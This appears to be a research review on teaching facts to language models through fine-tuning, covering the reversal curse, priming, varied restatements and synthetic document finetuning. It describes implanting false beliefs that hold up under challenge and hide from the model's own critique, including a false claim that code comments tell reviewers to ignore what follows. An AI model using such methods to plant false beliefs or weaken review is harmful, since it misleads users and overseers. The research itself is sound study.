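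Researchers have found ways to reduce the reversal curse without writing out the reversed sentences. Coda-Forno and colleagues preceded each full statement with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model sometimes had to predict the name from the description. This raised accuracy on reversed questions to 45.0% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy was 0%. Simple linear methods showed no closer relationship between the models' internal representations of the forward and reversed versions of a fact than between those of two unrelated facts. The training had apparently stored the reversed version separately instead of making the original usable in both directions.

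Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained a one-billion-weight model on facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with sentences that add no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then correctly answered about half of the questions of the form "The wife of Bob is?", up from almost none. It got nearly all of these questions right when the names were one token long, but only 10% when they were three tokens long. Some of its errors repeated the name in the question, as in "The wife of Bob is Bob".

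Invented names like Zorvathine usually split into several tokens, so a free-form reversed question, which requires generating the name, may be hard for reasons that have little to do with whether the model learned the fact. An easier test compares the log-probability of "Zorvathine" with that of other invented names. This test needs a comparison model trained on all the names equally often.

Replacing a true fact with a false one can also change a model's answers in one direction but not the other. In a side experiment, Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements about eleven capitals and trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on the false ones. The model gave the false capital on all 55 test prompts, but it still gave the true answer to 10 of 11 reversed questions and rejected all 11 false statements when asked about them. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in any order instead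 of writing from left to right, are less prone to the reversal curse but not free of it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how an edit can change the forward fact and leave the reverse unchanged. Reversed questions therefore need a separate score. Averaging them with the others would make a well-learned fact look half-learned, and would hide cases where the model has learned the false answer but still gives the true one when the question is reversed.

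### Checking that the answer stays where it belongs

All the questions so far test whether the model gives an answer when it should. A model that says "when cooled" about every metal would pass many of them.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this kind of spread "priming". They built a dataset named Outlandish, with 1,320 short texts ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. Each text contains one of twelve keywords, three each for colors, places, jobs and foods. They trained a model on one text at a time by inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. One text says that people most often associate joy with the color vermilion. A model trained on it also described human skin, sand and polluted water as vermilion.

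To measure the spread, Sun and colleagues take openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and compare the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average over openings of (probability after ÷ probability before)

They measure memorisation with the same ratio, using the opening from the training text. If the probability of "vermilion" after the sand opening rises from 0.00001 to 0.01, the ratio is 1,000, and the model will produce the word about once in a hundred tries. A rise from 0.00000001 to 0.00001 gives the same ratio, but the model would produce the word only about once in 100,000 tries. The probabilities are therefore worth recording along with the ratio.

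The keyword's probability in its text before training predicted how much priming would follow. Priming usually occurred when that probability was below about 0.001, and there was very little above that. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. The pattern appeared after just three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart. Openings on a different theme, such as countries when the keyword was a color, showed a much weaker effect. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it also weakened the link between low keyword probability and priming.

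This complicates the choice of facts that a model cannot guess, because such facts are surprising and therefore the most likely to leak. Measuring memorisation is also no substitute for measuring the leak, because over the first few training steps, priming rose along with memorisation in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma.

Sun and colleagues reduced priming in two ways while the model still learned the text. First, they rewrote the texts so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word, which cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in the other two models. The rewriting made the word less surprising but kept the content, so this is also good evidence that surprise causes priming. Second, they discarded the largest 8% of the weight changes, which cut the score by 96% in PaLM 2, though they could not explain why.

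For Zorvathine, suitable openings would be "Iron is a metal that melts when" and "Candle wax melts when". A third should use an invented metal that appears in no training text. If the model completes this opening with melting on cooling too, it may have learned that metals with strange names melt when cooled, and a correct answer about Zorvathine would be weak evidence that it had learned a fact about Zorvathine in particular.

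### Guess the Capital

In the test furthest from the training wording, the model must make a decision that depends on the fact but is not asked to state it. Tian and Rizoiu designed a game, Guess the Capital, that lets researchers trace a wrong decision to the answers that caused it.

They first train two copies of a model on the same material, except that the added statements name the true capital for one copy and a false capital for the other. Neither copy sees the game during training. The game then goes as follows:

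1. A board holds eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others.
2. Each card has its own pattern of seven yes-or-no answers. Any two patterns differ in exactly four places.
3. The model receives seven questions, one for each place in the pattern. Each names four of the cities and asks whether the country's capital is among them. The model never sees the whole board and doesn't know that a decision depends on its answers.
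4. A fixed rule, which Tian and Rizoiu call the decoder, compares the seven answers with the eight patterns and picks the card with the fewest mismatches. In a tie, it uses how strongly the model favored each answer.

The table shows three of the eight cards on an illustrative board for France, and a model that wavers between Paris and Berlin.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
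| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Model's answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | |

Only questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 have different expected answers for Paris and Berlin. A model that consistently treats Berlin as the capital gives the Berlin pattern of answers, and the decoder picks Berlin even if one answer is wrong. Here the model's answers match Berlin on two of the four questions and Paris on the other two. Madrid ties with both, although no answer was specific to Madrid.

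Tian and Rizoiu compared the game with direct probes, which are openings that call for the capital. A model fails a probe if it gives the false capital a higher average log-probability per token than the true one. After 1,000 false statements per country, the eight models tested failed 95.8 to 100% of direct probes but led to the false card only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time in the game.

| Model | Direct probes: false capital | Game: false card after true / false training | Game: correct card after true / false training |
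|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% / 5.6% | 88.7% / 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B seems to have learned to recite the false capitals while still acting on the true ones. It plays almost perfectly after training on the true capitals, so it can handle the questions, and after training on the false ones it still leads the decoder to the true capital 96.1% of the time. The same conclusion is much less safe for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which finds the correct card only 56.5% of the time even after training on the true capitals. Much of its apparent failure to act on the false capitals may be due to an inability to play.

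The gap comes partly from the format, since the direct probe compares only two cities, but mainly from the change of question. When Tian and Rizoiu had Qwen2.5-0.5B choose directly among all eight cities, it still chose the false one 94.5% of the time. On a single question that separates the true capital from the false one, its answer matched the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27 to 29% for models trained on the truth.

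The decoder lowers the figure further, because the false card normally needs at least three of the four separating answers to beat the true one. If each answer independently had a 42.4% chance of going the false way, three or more would do so 21% of the time. The same calculation for the truthfully trained models gives 6 to 7%. Both results are close to the measured 21.3% and 6.9%, but this may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. A decision rule that needed only one answer would show more of the false fact's effect. The direct probes and the game also compute their scores differently, so the difference between their percentages is not a meaningful measure of how much of the fact went unused.

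False training still turned few correct choices into false ones after Tian and Rizoiu removed true statements that might also have limited its effect. The recipe for the two smallest Qwen models included 465 true statements about each country alongside the 1,000 false ones. In one extra run for each model without the true statements, the excess over the disagreement between truthfully trained models was 4.2 and 1.5 percentage points.

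Training on false statements also produced errors with no obvious link to the false capital. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy, while its choices of the false card rose by only 10.3 points. The Madrid example shows how a model that is inconsistent about the capital can make such errors, but a model that had become worse at the task generally would make them too. Questions that put the true and false capitals on the same side help distinguish these explanations, because the right answer doesn't depend on which capital the model accepts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy on those questions rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, while accuracy on the questions that separate the capitals fell from 68.7% to 54.7%, which suggests that the false fact caused the errors. In a separate Gemma run with fewer false statements, accuracy fell on both kinds of question, which looks more like general damage.

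A model's decision can also fail to reflect a taught fact because the model can reach the decision another way. Tian and Rizoiu asked three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had been taught false capitals, about the currency or continent of a capital's country. When asked for the answer alone, the models gave the one that matched the false capital in 1 of 231 cases. When told to name the capital first, they did so in 63. One model gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency, but named Berlin and then the euro when it had to state Chile's capital first. A model can have learned that Chile uses the peso separately from what it learned about the capital, so it can answer the short question without the false fact. A decision test has to rule out such shortcuts or, as here, ask in a way that makes the model use the fact.

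A model can also pass a direct probe and still make the wrong decision. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training turned a correct choice into the false one. For these facts, the gap between the false and the true capital in log-probability per token had narrowed from −18.4 to −0.15, so the true capital was only just ahead. Recording this margin would catch the change, which a test that records only the preferred answer would almost entirely miss. Even a restored preference for the truth may not ensure good decisions, since some models that Tian and Rizoiu retrained on the true capitals passed the direct probes again but still played the game badly.

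## Teaching a fact with fixed sentences, prompts and restatements

After writing the test questions, the experimenter chooses what text to train on. The simplest choice is the sentence itself, repeated many times. The table gives sample training rows for this recipe and three others, using Zorvathine and a second invented metal, Tavolite.

| Recipe | Prompt (no loss) | Text the model learns to produce |
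|---|---|---|
| One repeated sentence | none | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below -10 °C. |
| Prompt and answer | Tell me a fact about Zorvathine. | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below -10 °C. |
| Mixture: a statement | none | Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below -10 °C. |
| Mixture: a question about another fact | What makes Tavolite melt? | Warming it above 80 °C. |
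| Varied restatements: a rewording | Describe Zorvathine's melting behavior. | It turns liquid once the temperature drops under -10 °C. |
| Varied restatements: a consequence | Someone leaves a Zorvathine ring outside at -20 °C. What happens? | The ring melts. |

The mixture contains statements about both metals but questions only about Tavolite, so every question about Zorvathine is still held out for the test.

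### One biography per person

The best-known evidence against using a single wording comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote each a biography with one sentence per attribute. A typical biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and later names her employer, Meta Platforms.

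They trained small models from scratch, first on the biographies alone and then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same kinds of questions about the other half, whose biographies had been in the training data but whose questions had not. For the last row of the table, they instead mixed the questions about the first half into the training from the start.

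| Training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography each, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography each, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography each in the same order, with questions mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

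The models in the first row failed even though they had memorised the biographies. While reading one, they predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. A model five times larger still failed after seeing the biographies 1,350 times. The only partial success was on the birth date, which always came straight after the name. Its 33% accuracy accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average.

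To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier reading the state just after the name predicted the employer correctly only 2% of the time. Accuracy stayed about that low until the words immediately before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to predict "Meta Platforms" from all the text before it, including the birthday, city, university and major. A question about Anya's employer supplies only her name, which was not enough for the model to predict the answer. When the model had trained on five wordings in random order, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly from the name onwards.

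This also explains why shuffling helped more than rewording. If the sentences always come in the same order, a reworded biography still gives the birthday and university before the employer, so the model can still use them as cues. When the order varies across a person's biographies, the name is the only cue that always comes first. Giving each person a single random order doesn't have this benefit, because the model is still trained on that person's facts in only one order. Repeating the full name in every sentence, instead of using "she", also helped.

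A fact taught in one short sentence should suffer less from this problem. Only the words "is a metal that melts when" separate Zorvathine from its answer, so the model has no other facts to rely on. The 9.7% reflects the fact's position in the fifth or sixth sentence of a memorised paragraph as much as its wording, so other experiments that repeat a sentence will not necessarily find the same result.

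### Why questions about some people help with others

The 86.6% in the last row is odd because the biographies were the same ones that gave 9.7%, with a single version of each. The model had still seen no questions about the people in the test.

The order in which the model learned suggests an explanation. It first learned to answer the questions about the first half of the people, then got better at predicting their biographies, and only later at predicting the biographies of the others. Accuracy on questions about the others rose last. To answer the training questions, the model had to connect each attribute directly to a name, because the questions gave no other information about the person. The same connection also helps it predict the biographies. After learning to store half of the biographies this way, the model apparently stores the rest the same way, so it can answer questions about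 those people too.

When the questions come in a second stage, the model has already stored all the biographies in a form that depends on earlier sentences. It then reduces its loss by learning the new answers one by one. After full fine-tuning, it gave near-perfect answers about the people in the question set but could answer almost no questions about the others.

Restating facts about some people can also help a model recall facts about others. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and used training questions only about them. Accuracy for the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not produce this gain, so the extra material has to present similar facts in a similar form. Someone with a thousand facts to teach may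 therefore be able to restate only some of them and still improve the model's accuracy on the rest.

These models were trained only on biographies and questions, whereas most experiments start with a model already trained on English text. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on pretrained models in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them, either in two stages or mixed together.

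| Attribute, in biography order | Two stages | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could complete at least 97% of the biographies and answer at least 98% of the training questions, so neither had learned less. The mixed model also didn't get much more practice, since the batch sizes and step counts imply that it processed only 5 to 6% more examples than the two stages combined. Pythia, an older pretrained model, did worse overall but showed the same pattern, 10.5% against 48.9%.

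The two-stage scores fall steadily for facts later in the biography, except in the last row, blood type, which has only a few possible values to guess from. Pretraining therefore reduced the failure but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal state just before it stated a person's job in the biography with its state when it answered a question about that job. In the two-stage model, the states differed enough that a classifier trained on one did much worse on the other. Most of this difference disappeared when they cut the biography down to the name and the job sentence, so the three sentences that had come before the job were evidently a bigger obstacle than the question format.

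In a longer version of the study, Zhang and colleagues followed the two kinds of example through training. Mixed training minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = loss on biographies + loss on questions

Two-stage training minimises the loss on biographies and then the loss on questions, while mixed training minimises their sum. The changes to the model's internal states that would lower the two losses for the same fact pointed in similar directions throughout mixed training, even for people with no training questions, but not in two-stage training. For one attribute, the internal states for the biography and the question ended up similar enough for successful recall in 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training.

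### Prompts, and where the loss falls

In the second recipe, the loss covers only the response to a prompt that elicits the fact, so the experimenter chooses exactly what the model must supply. If the prompt is "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when", all of the loss falls on "cooled below -10 °C". If the prompt is "Tell me a fact about Zorvathine" and the response is the whole sentence, some of the loss falls on the opening words "Zorvathine is a metal that". Neither example trains the model to produce the name from the description, so a reversed question needs its own training example.

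*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) uses this recipe to teach 1,935 obscure facts with passages from Wikipedia. Another language model writes five rewordings of each fact, and each rewording becomes the response to a generic request drawn from a list of 25, such as "What can you tell me about" followed by the name. A sentence taken from a passage often begins with "it" or "she", and training on "It melts when cooled below -10 °C" would teach nothing about Zorvathine. Before the rewording, a model therefore rewrites the sentence to name its subject, without adding anything else.

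Changing only the request has a limited effect because the response always starts the same way. The words immediately before "cooled" are always "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when". A model trained like this could learn to respond to any question about Zorvathine by reciting the training sentence, which would earn lenient credit on most questions and strict credit on few.

The choice of task also matters. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) taught the same 126 facts about recent events, such as the 2024 Olympics, through four tasks. The rows below apply these tasks to Zorvathine, and the scores are averages over the five models in the paper's main comparison. Direct questions ask for the fact in new words, while broader questions ask for something that depends on it.

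| Task | Prompt | Response | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Below what temperature does Zorvathine melt? | -10 °C | 53% | 24% |
| Blank | Zorvathine melts when cooled below ___. | -10 °C | 34% | 15% |
| Translation | the fact in French | the fact in English | 16% | 12% |
| Conversion to JSON, a data format | the fact in English | the fact with its dates, places and people labelled | 20% | 16% |

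Jan and colleagues report an average of 48% after training on questions, but their scores for the individual models average 53%. Four of these models have a reported baseline, and they answered between 2% and 16% of the direct questions correctly before training, so training on translation taught some of them very little. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, learned more from every task, but the ranking of the tasks stayed the same. It scored 72% after training on questions and 34% after training on translation.

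In translation and conversion, the prompt already contains the answer, so the model can reach a low loss by copying it without storing anything. The question and the blank leave the answer out. This explains most of the difference more simply than their conclusion that a model retains more from tasks that require comprehension. Questions probably beat blanks because the test also consists of questions, even though its wording shares only names with the training rows. A row is a poor way to teach a fact if the response can be worked out from the prompt, and an experimenter can apply this rule without defining comprehension.

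The broader scores deserve less weight. One question asks for a list of all US presidents who have faced an assassination attempt, to test whether a model learned about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life. A model that learned the fact could still omit it from a long list. The automatic grader was also instructed to reject only answers that contradicted the taught fact, so an incomplete list could pass.

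### Two fixed formats against 24 varied examples

The biographies don't show how well repetition works for a single short fact in a modern chat model. O'Neill and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with 247 invented facts, most of which, like Zorvathine's melting, contradict common knowledge. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights and turned off step-by-step reasoning.

One version of each model trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. The other trained on 24 examples of four kinds: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule that the fact breaks. The basic run had 24 steps with one example per step, so the second version saw each example once. The main runs trained a fresh rank-16 LoRA adapter on all attention and feed-forward matrices. For the smaller model, the researchers repeated the comparison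 with full fine-tuning, choosing a learning rate at which lenient accuracy after the first fact roughly matched LoRA's.

Lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 26 to 28 points after training on the repeated statement and by 3 to 4 points after training on the varied examples, in both model sizes and with both ways of changing the weights. The repeated-statement models did well on recall and paraphrase questions but fell behind on application, composition and counterfactual questions. This failure is much milder than the one Allen-Zhu and Li found, as one would expect when teaching an isolated sentence to a model that can already answer questions.

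Too little practice could have caused the gap, so the researchers extended the repetition from 24 steps to 192. In this single run, recall and paraphrase stayed high, but the three harder types showed no consistent improvement. Once a model has learned to produce the sentence, further steps can hardly teach it anything because there is almost no loss left.

The worked conclusions among the varied examples were not the main cause either. When O'Neill and colleagues trained for 192 steps on 24 prompts that asked only for recall or restatement, the gap on 32 set-aside facts was 5.4 points over three random seeds, compared with 27.4 points for the repeated statement. Learning to state the fact in response to many different prompts was enough for the model to use it in kinds of answers it had not been trained to give.

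The result is unlikely to be an accident. With 192 steps, the repeated-statement gap was larger for every harder question type in all three seeds. Some answers reached the length limit and may have been cut off before the conclusion, but excluding them changed the repeated-statement gaps by less than two points.

The size of the advantage depended on the training method. In distillation, one copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and a second copy without the fact is trained to match the first copy's token probabilities. With this method, repeating two fixed prompts still gave a larger gap than varying them, but the difference was small with LoRA. One of the 16 combinations of data, method and type of update was dropped because the model produced only repetitive text.

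The main weakness in the comparison is that the two kinds of data did not change the weights equally. Over 24 steps, repeating one sentence changes the weights more than training on 24 different examples does. This matters most for how long older facts are retained, where the varied examples also did better over a sequence of twenty facts. It seems less likely to explain the gap right after training, since the models had learned the statement and could produce it.

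### When rewording helps, and cheaper substitutes

Varied wording does not always help. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained models on recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports, repeating either the original text or a cycle of the original and nine paraphrases. With small batches, repeating the original improved the models for about 20 presentations and then made them sharply worse, while the cycle with paraphrases kept improving them for about 40. The exception was the smallest model, with a billion weights, which paraphrasing slightly harmed.

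Every batch contained general text, and larger batches contained more of it. At a batch size of 256, training on the repeated original was stable and worked nearly as well as training on paraphrases for questions that required inference. For questions about stated facts, it worked slightly better in two of the models. General text apparently prevents the same overfitting that paraphrases prevent, so combining them adds little benefit. Lee and colleagues use this to reconcile two earlier findings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording helped greatly with batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues found in 2024 that it harmed factual learning with batches of 2,048. Rewording should help most in a setup like that of O'Neill and colleagues, who trained on one example at a time with no general text.

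The number of wordings needed depends on whether the model learns something from them that carries over to new ones. Li's memory table does not, because it looks up each fact by the last few words of the prompt. Storing each fact under all five test wordings ranked the right answer first every time, but took five times as many entries. Those five had then become training wordings, so the result doesn't show whether a sixth would work. Any training method should be tested on restatements that were kept out of training and are unlike the ones used in it.

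Writing good restatements usually takes a capable language model. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, propose damaging the input instead. They replace a random subset of the input tokens with other tokens but keep the original next tokens as the targets. A Zorvathine row might become:

| | |
|---|---|
| Input | Zorvathine is river metal that melts seven |
| Next token to predict | cooled |

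Each pass damages different words, so the model can't rely on any one of them being there. The method adds almost no overhead per row and reduces the need for paraphrases, but it keeps the word order and never turns the statement into a question. An experimenter testing whether wording matters should not count damaged copies as new wordings.

### Packing in more facts

All of these recipes become less reliable as the number of facts grows, and accuracy drops first on reworded questions. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) invented facts that each link a random name to a digit from 0 to 9, and taught each fact through two sentence templates. A random guess among the ten digits is wrong 90% of the time. The table shows the error rates of a 32-billion-weight model with a rank-16 adapter.

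| Facts taught | Direct question | Paraphrased question | Relation reworded | Names never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 19.4% | 88.9% |
| 2,048 | 5.2% | 19.6% | 23.8% | 90.1% |
| 8,192 | 33.4% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 89.7% |
| 28,672 | 84.6% | 87.8% | 89.1% | 90.2% |

With 2,048 facts, the model answered 95% of direct questions correctly but got almost a quarter of the most heavily reworded questions wrong. Someone who tested only direct questions would miss those errors and might well add more facts. With 8,192 facts, the model answered two thirds of the direct questions and well under half of the reworded ones. A pilot with twenty facts can't reveal this gap, so the test of rewording has to use as many facts as the final experiment.

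Wang and colleagues explain the errors by limited memory. A random digit takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to store exactly. If a memory has only r bits for each fact, the lowest possible error rate D satisfies

r = log₂ 10 − h(D) − D log₂ 9, where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

With 3.2 bits per fact, the error can be as low as 1.1%, but with 0.64 bits it is at least 53%. In line with this, a higher rank postponed the failure. On direct questions about 8,192 facts, Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 70.4% with rank 4, 38.2% with rank 16 and 10.5% with rank 64. Structure in the facts also reduced the error, from 44.7% to 9.1% when 8,192 questions depended on only 820 underlying facts.

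The adapters probably did not run out of bits, though. The digits for 8,192 facts come to about 27,000 bits. By the lower of the estimates from Tan and colleagues, a rank-16 adapter for one large matrix could hold about 262,000 bits, and these adapters covered three matrices in every layer. The names take up space too, but probably not enough to fill the adapters. The 32-billion-weight model saw each fact only 16 times, eight times in each template, and training on thousands of similar facts changed the same weights, so learning one fact could interfere with another. More training or more varied rows might therefore have moved the limit. Wang and colleagues treat rank only as a rough stand-in for memory.

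### Choosing a recipe

To get a model to know and use a fact, developers should train it on varied restatements. O'Neill and colleagues' control suggests that two dozen prompts for recall and rewording account for most of the benefit. Training examples that state the fact's consequences can be added if the test doesn't rely on the same conclusions. With a large set of facts, it makes sense to mix questions about some of them into the same training run as the statements and keep questions about the rest for testing. Adding the questions after training on the statements is riskier. In longer material, the order of the facts should vary along with the wording, and each sentence should name its subject. Training on whole documents extends this approach.

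A fixed sentence is better when the experiment depends on knowing exactly what wording the model was trained on. For example, an experimenter might train the wording away to see whether the fact survives. If the model was trained on 24 restatements, a correct answer to a new question might come from one that the suppression data missed. With a single sentence, the experimenter can measure how much each test question overlaps with it and track its log-probability through every later stage. Varied training would also make it impossible to measure how far a fact spreads from one wording.

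When a fact is taught with one fixed sentence, a failed answer to a reworded question is hard to interpret, because the model may never have been able to answer it. The reworded questions must therefore be asked both before and after any suppression. If the model already fails them all, the only thing left to suppress is the sentence itself. A sensible design is to teach some facts with a fixed sentence and others with restatements, then swap the two groups in a second run. The restated facts show what the model can do with a well-taught fact, and the fixed sentences keep the wording controlled.

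Training on a fixed form can also be a deliberate first step. Wu and colleagues joined invented pairs with a meaningless marker and found that the more thoroughly a model had memorised them, the more it gained from later training on real questions. They had it memorise 100 pairs of books and authors, then trained it once on 50 of them with a single real prompt. It then answered 35% of differently worded prompts correctly if it had first seen the pairs three times, 89% if six times and 98% if ten. Training on one pair with one prompt for eight passes was enough for about 75%. Averaged over several relations, the method reached about 90% accuracy with half as many training tokens as ordinary fine-tuning on ten prompts needed to reach the same accuracy.

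This seems to contradict the biographies, where later training on questions about half of the people barely helped the model answer questions about the rest. The most likely reason is that the answer in Wu and colleagues' rows comes right after the name and the marker, with no other facts in between for the model to use as cues. Wu and colleagues also started from pretrained models. The marker was necessary, because memorising the pairs without it did not carry over to real questions.

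The result also suggests that later training may affect an experiment with a fixed sentence. A few question-and-answer rows about Tavolite, added later for an unrelated reason, could teach the model how to answer questions about Zorvathine. If the model then passes a test it failed before, the later rows have made the old fact accessible without stating it. Showing that the fact came from the first round of training requires a comparison model trained on the same rows but never on the Zorvathine sentence.

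## Teaching a fact with many documents

Synthetic document finetuning extends the idea of varied restatements to thousands of documents. The experimenter has a language model write news articles, textbook passages and reports that all treat a claim as true, then trains another model on them as ordinary text. The method is most useful for claims that a model would otherwise reject, because the documents can supply background, evidence and consequences along with the claim.

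### From a description to a training set

Slocum and colleagues used the following recipe in October 2025, teaching one claim to each model:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. A description of inverse-cube gravity, for example, should settle whether a year on Earth still has the same length.
2. Have a language model list types of document, then ideas for documents of each type, and then write the documents.
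3. Have the language model criticise and revise each document. One round of revision strengthened the trained model's belief, but a second did not strengthen it further.
4. Train on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using the next-token loss and a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

The documents averaged about 500 tokens and totaled 20 million tokens. Generating them cost roughly $80 per claim. Models usually began to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

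A model generating many documents tends to repeat the same names and phrases unless it is prompted to vary them. In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2026), Højmark and Scheurer of the safety organisation Apollo Research report that the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their documents. They fixed this by listing names and phrases to avoid and adding random names to the generation prompts. They also recommend reading about five documents before generating the rest, then having a model filter out documents that misstate the claim or have unwanted implications. Sutradhar and Roger added a rule-based filter that removed very short documents and any containing words that would reveal them as synthetic.

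### Which features of the documents matter

To find out what makes the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues changed one feature at a time and retrained the model.

| Change to the documents | Effect on the model's belief |
|---|---|
| Remove contradictions with the description | Much stronger |
| State the claim more clearly and directly | Much stronger |
| Make the documents look more realistic | Little change |
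| Cite famous institutions, invented ones or none | No difference |
| Replace technical language with everyday language | Somewhat weaker on some tests |
| Use more varied generation prompts, still with 40,000 documents | Little change on direct questions, much stronger in related tasks |

The documents' realism mattered little. Before training on them, the model rated many as obviously machine-written when asked, but it still came to accept their claims after training. Even openly labelling the documents as false weakened the model's belief in only the least plausible claims.

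The result in the last row matches the effect of restating a single sentence in varied ways. In a low-variety case, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description. The model could answer direct questions about the claim but used it less elsewhere.

Repeating a smaller set of documents works for plausible claims but can be less effective for implausible ones. Researchers trained a model on the false claim that programmers commonly mark code with a comment telling reviewers to ignore what follows. The model agreed with the claim 80% of the time when they used 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time when they used 2,000 for the same number of training steps.

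### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely a taught fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They measure whether the model uses the fact in related contexts, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the fact resembles that for facts learned in pretraining. They tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and compared training on documents with two methods that require less computation.

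The first was prompting. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes a weight matrix directly, treating it as a lookup table. It finds the internal pattern for a subject such as "cake baking temperature" and adjusts the matrix so that this pattern leads to 450 °F instead of 350 °F. It limits the adjustment to directions that a large set of other facts does not use.

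The researchers tested whether the model used each claim in related contexts. They set tasks that depended on the claim, asked about its consequences, and asked for rough numerical estimates. For the cake claim, they asked for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use most claims, while AlphaEdit largely failed. AlphaEdit can replace one object with another, but a description with many causes and consequences has to be split into dozens of such replacements, and the edited model did not connect them into a coherent account. Adding more rewrites of each statement did not help.

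Claims taught through documents held up under challenge much better than claims given in a prompt. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had failed.

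The document-trained models also kept most claims through a four-turn debate with another model. When asked to criticise a text containing the false claim, they usually could not find it. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position during that reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

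Prompting is at a disadvantage in these tests because a prompted model still has the true fact in its weights and can ignore the prompt. This also makes the tests useful for distinguishing belief from role-play, which plain questions cannot do. When the researchers told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to examine its answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that experimenters who train a model on documents still have to test whether it believes the fact, because it may be playing a role or hold the belief only in some contexts.

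Evidence was more effective than argument at getting the document-trained models to give up the false claim. They often did so when a simulated web search returned the true account. The original model was about as easily swayed by a search that returned the false account, so the cause is probably more a general tendency to trust search results than a weakness in the taught belief.

**Internal representation.** To examine the model's internal activity, Slocum and colleagues used truth probes. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations, the numbers inside the network at one layer, and estimates whether the model is processing a true statement:

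p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

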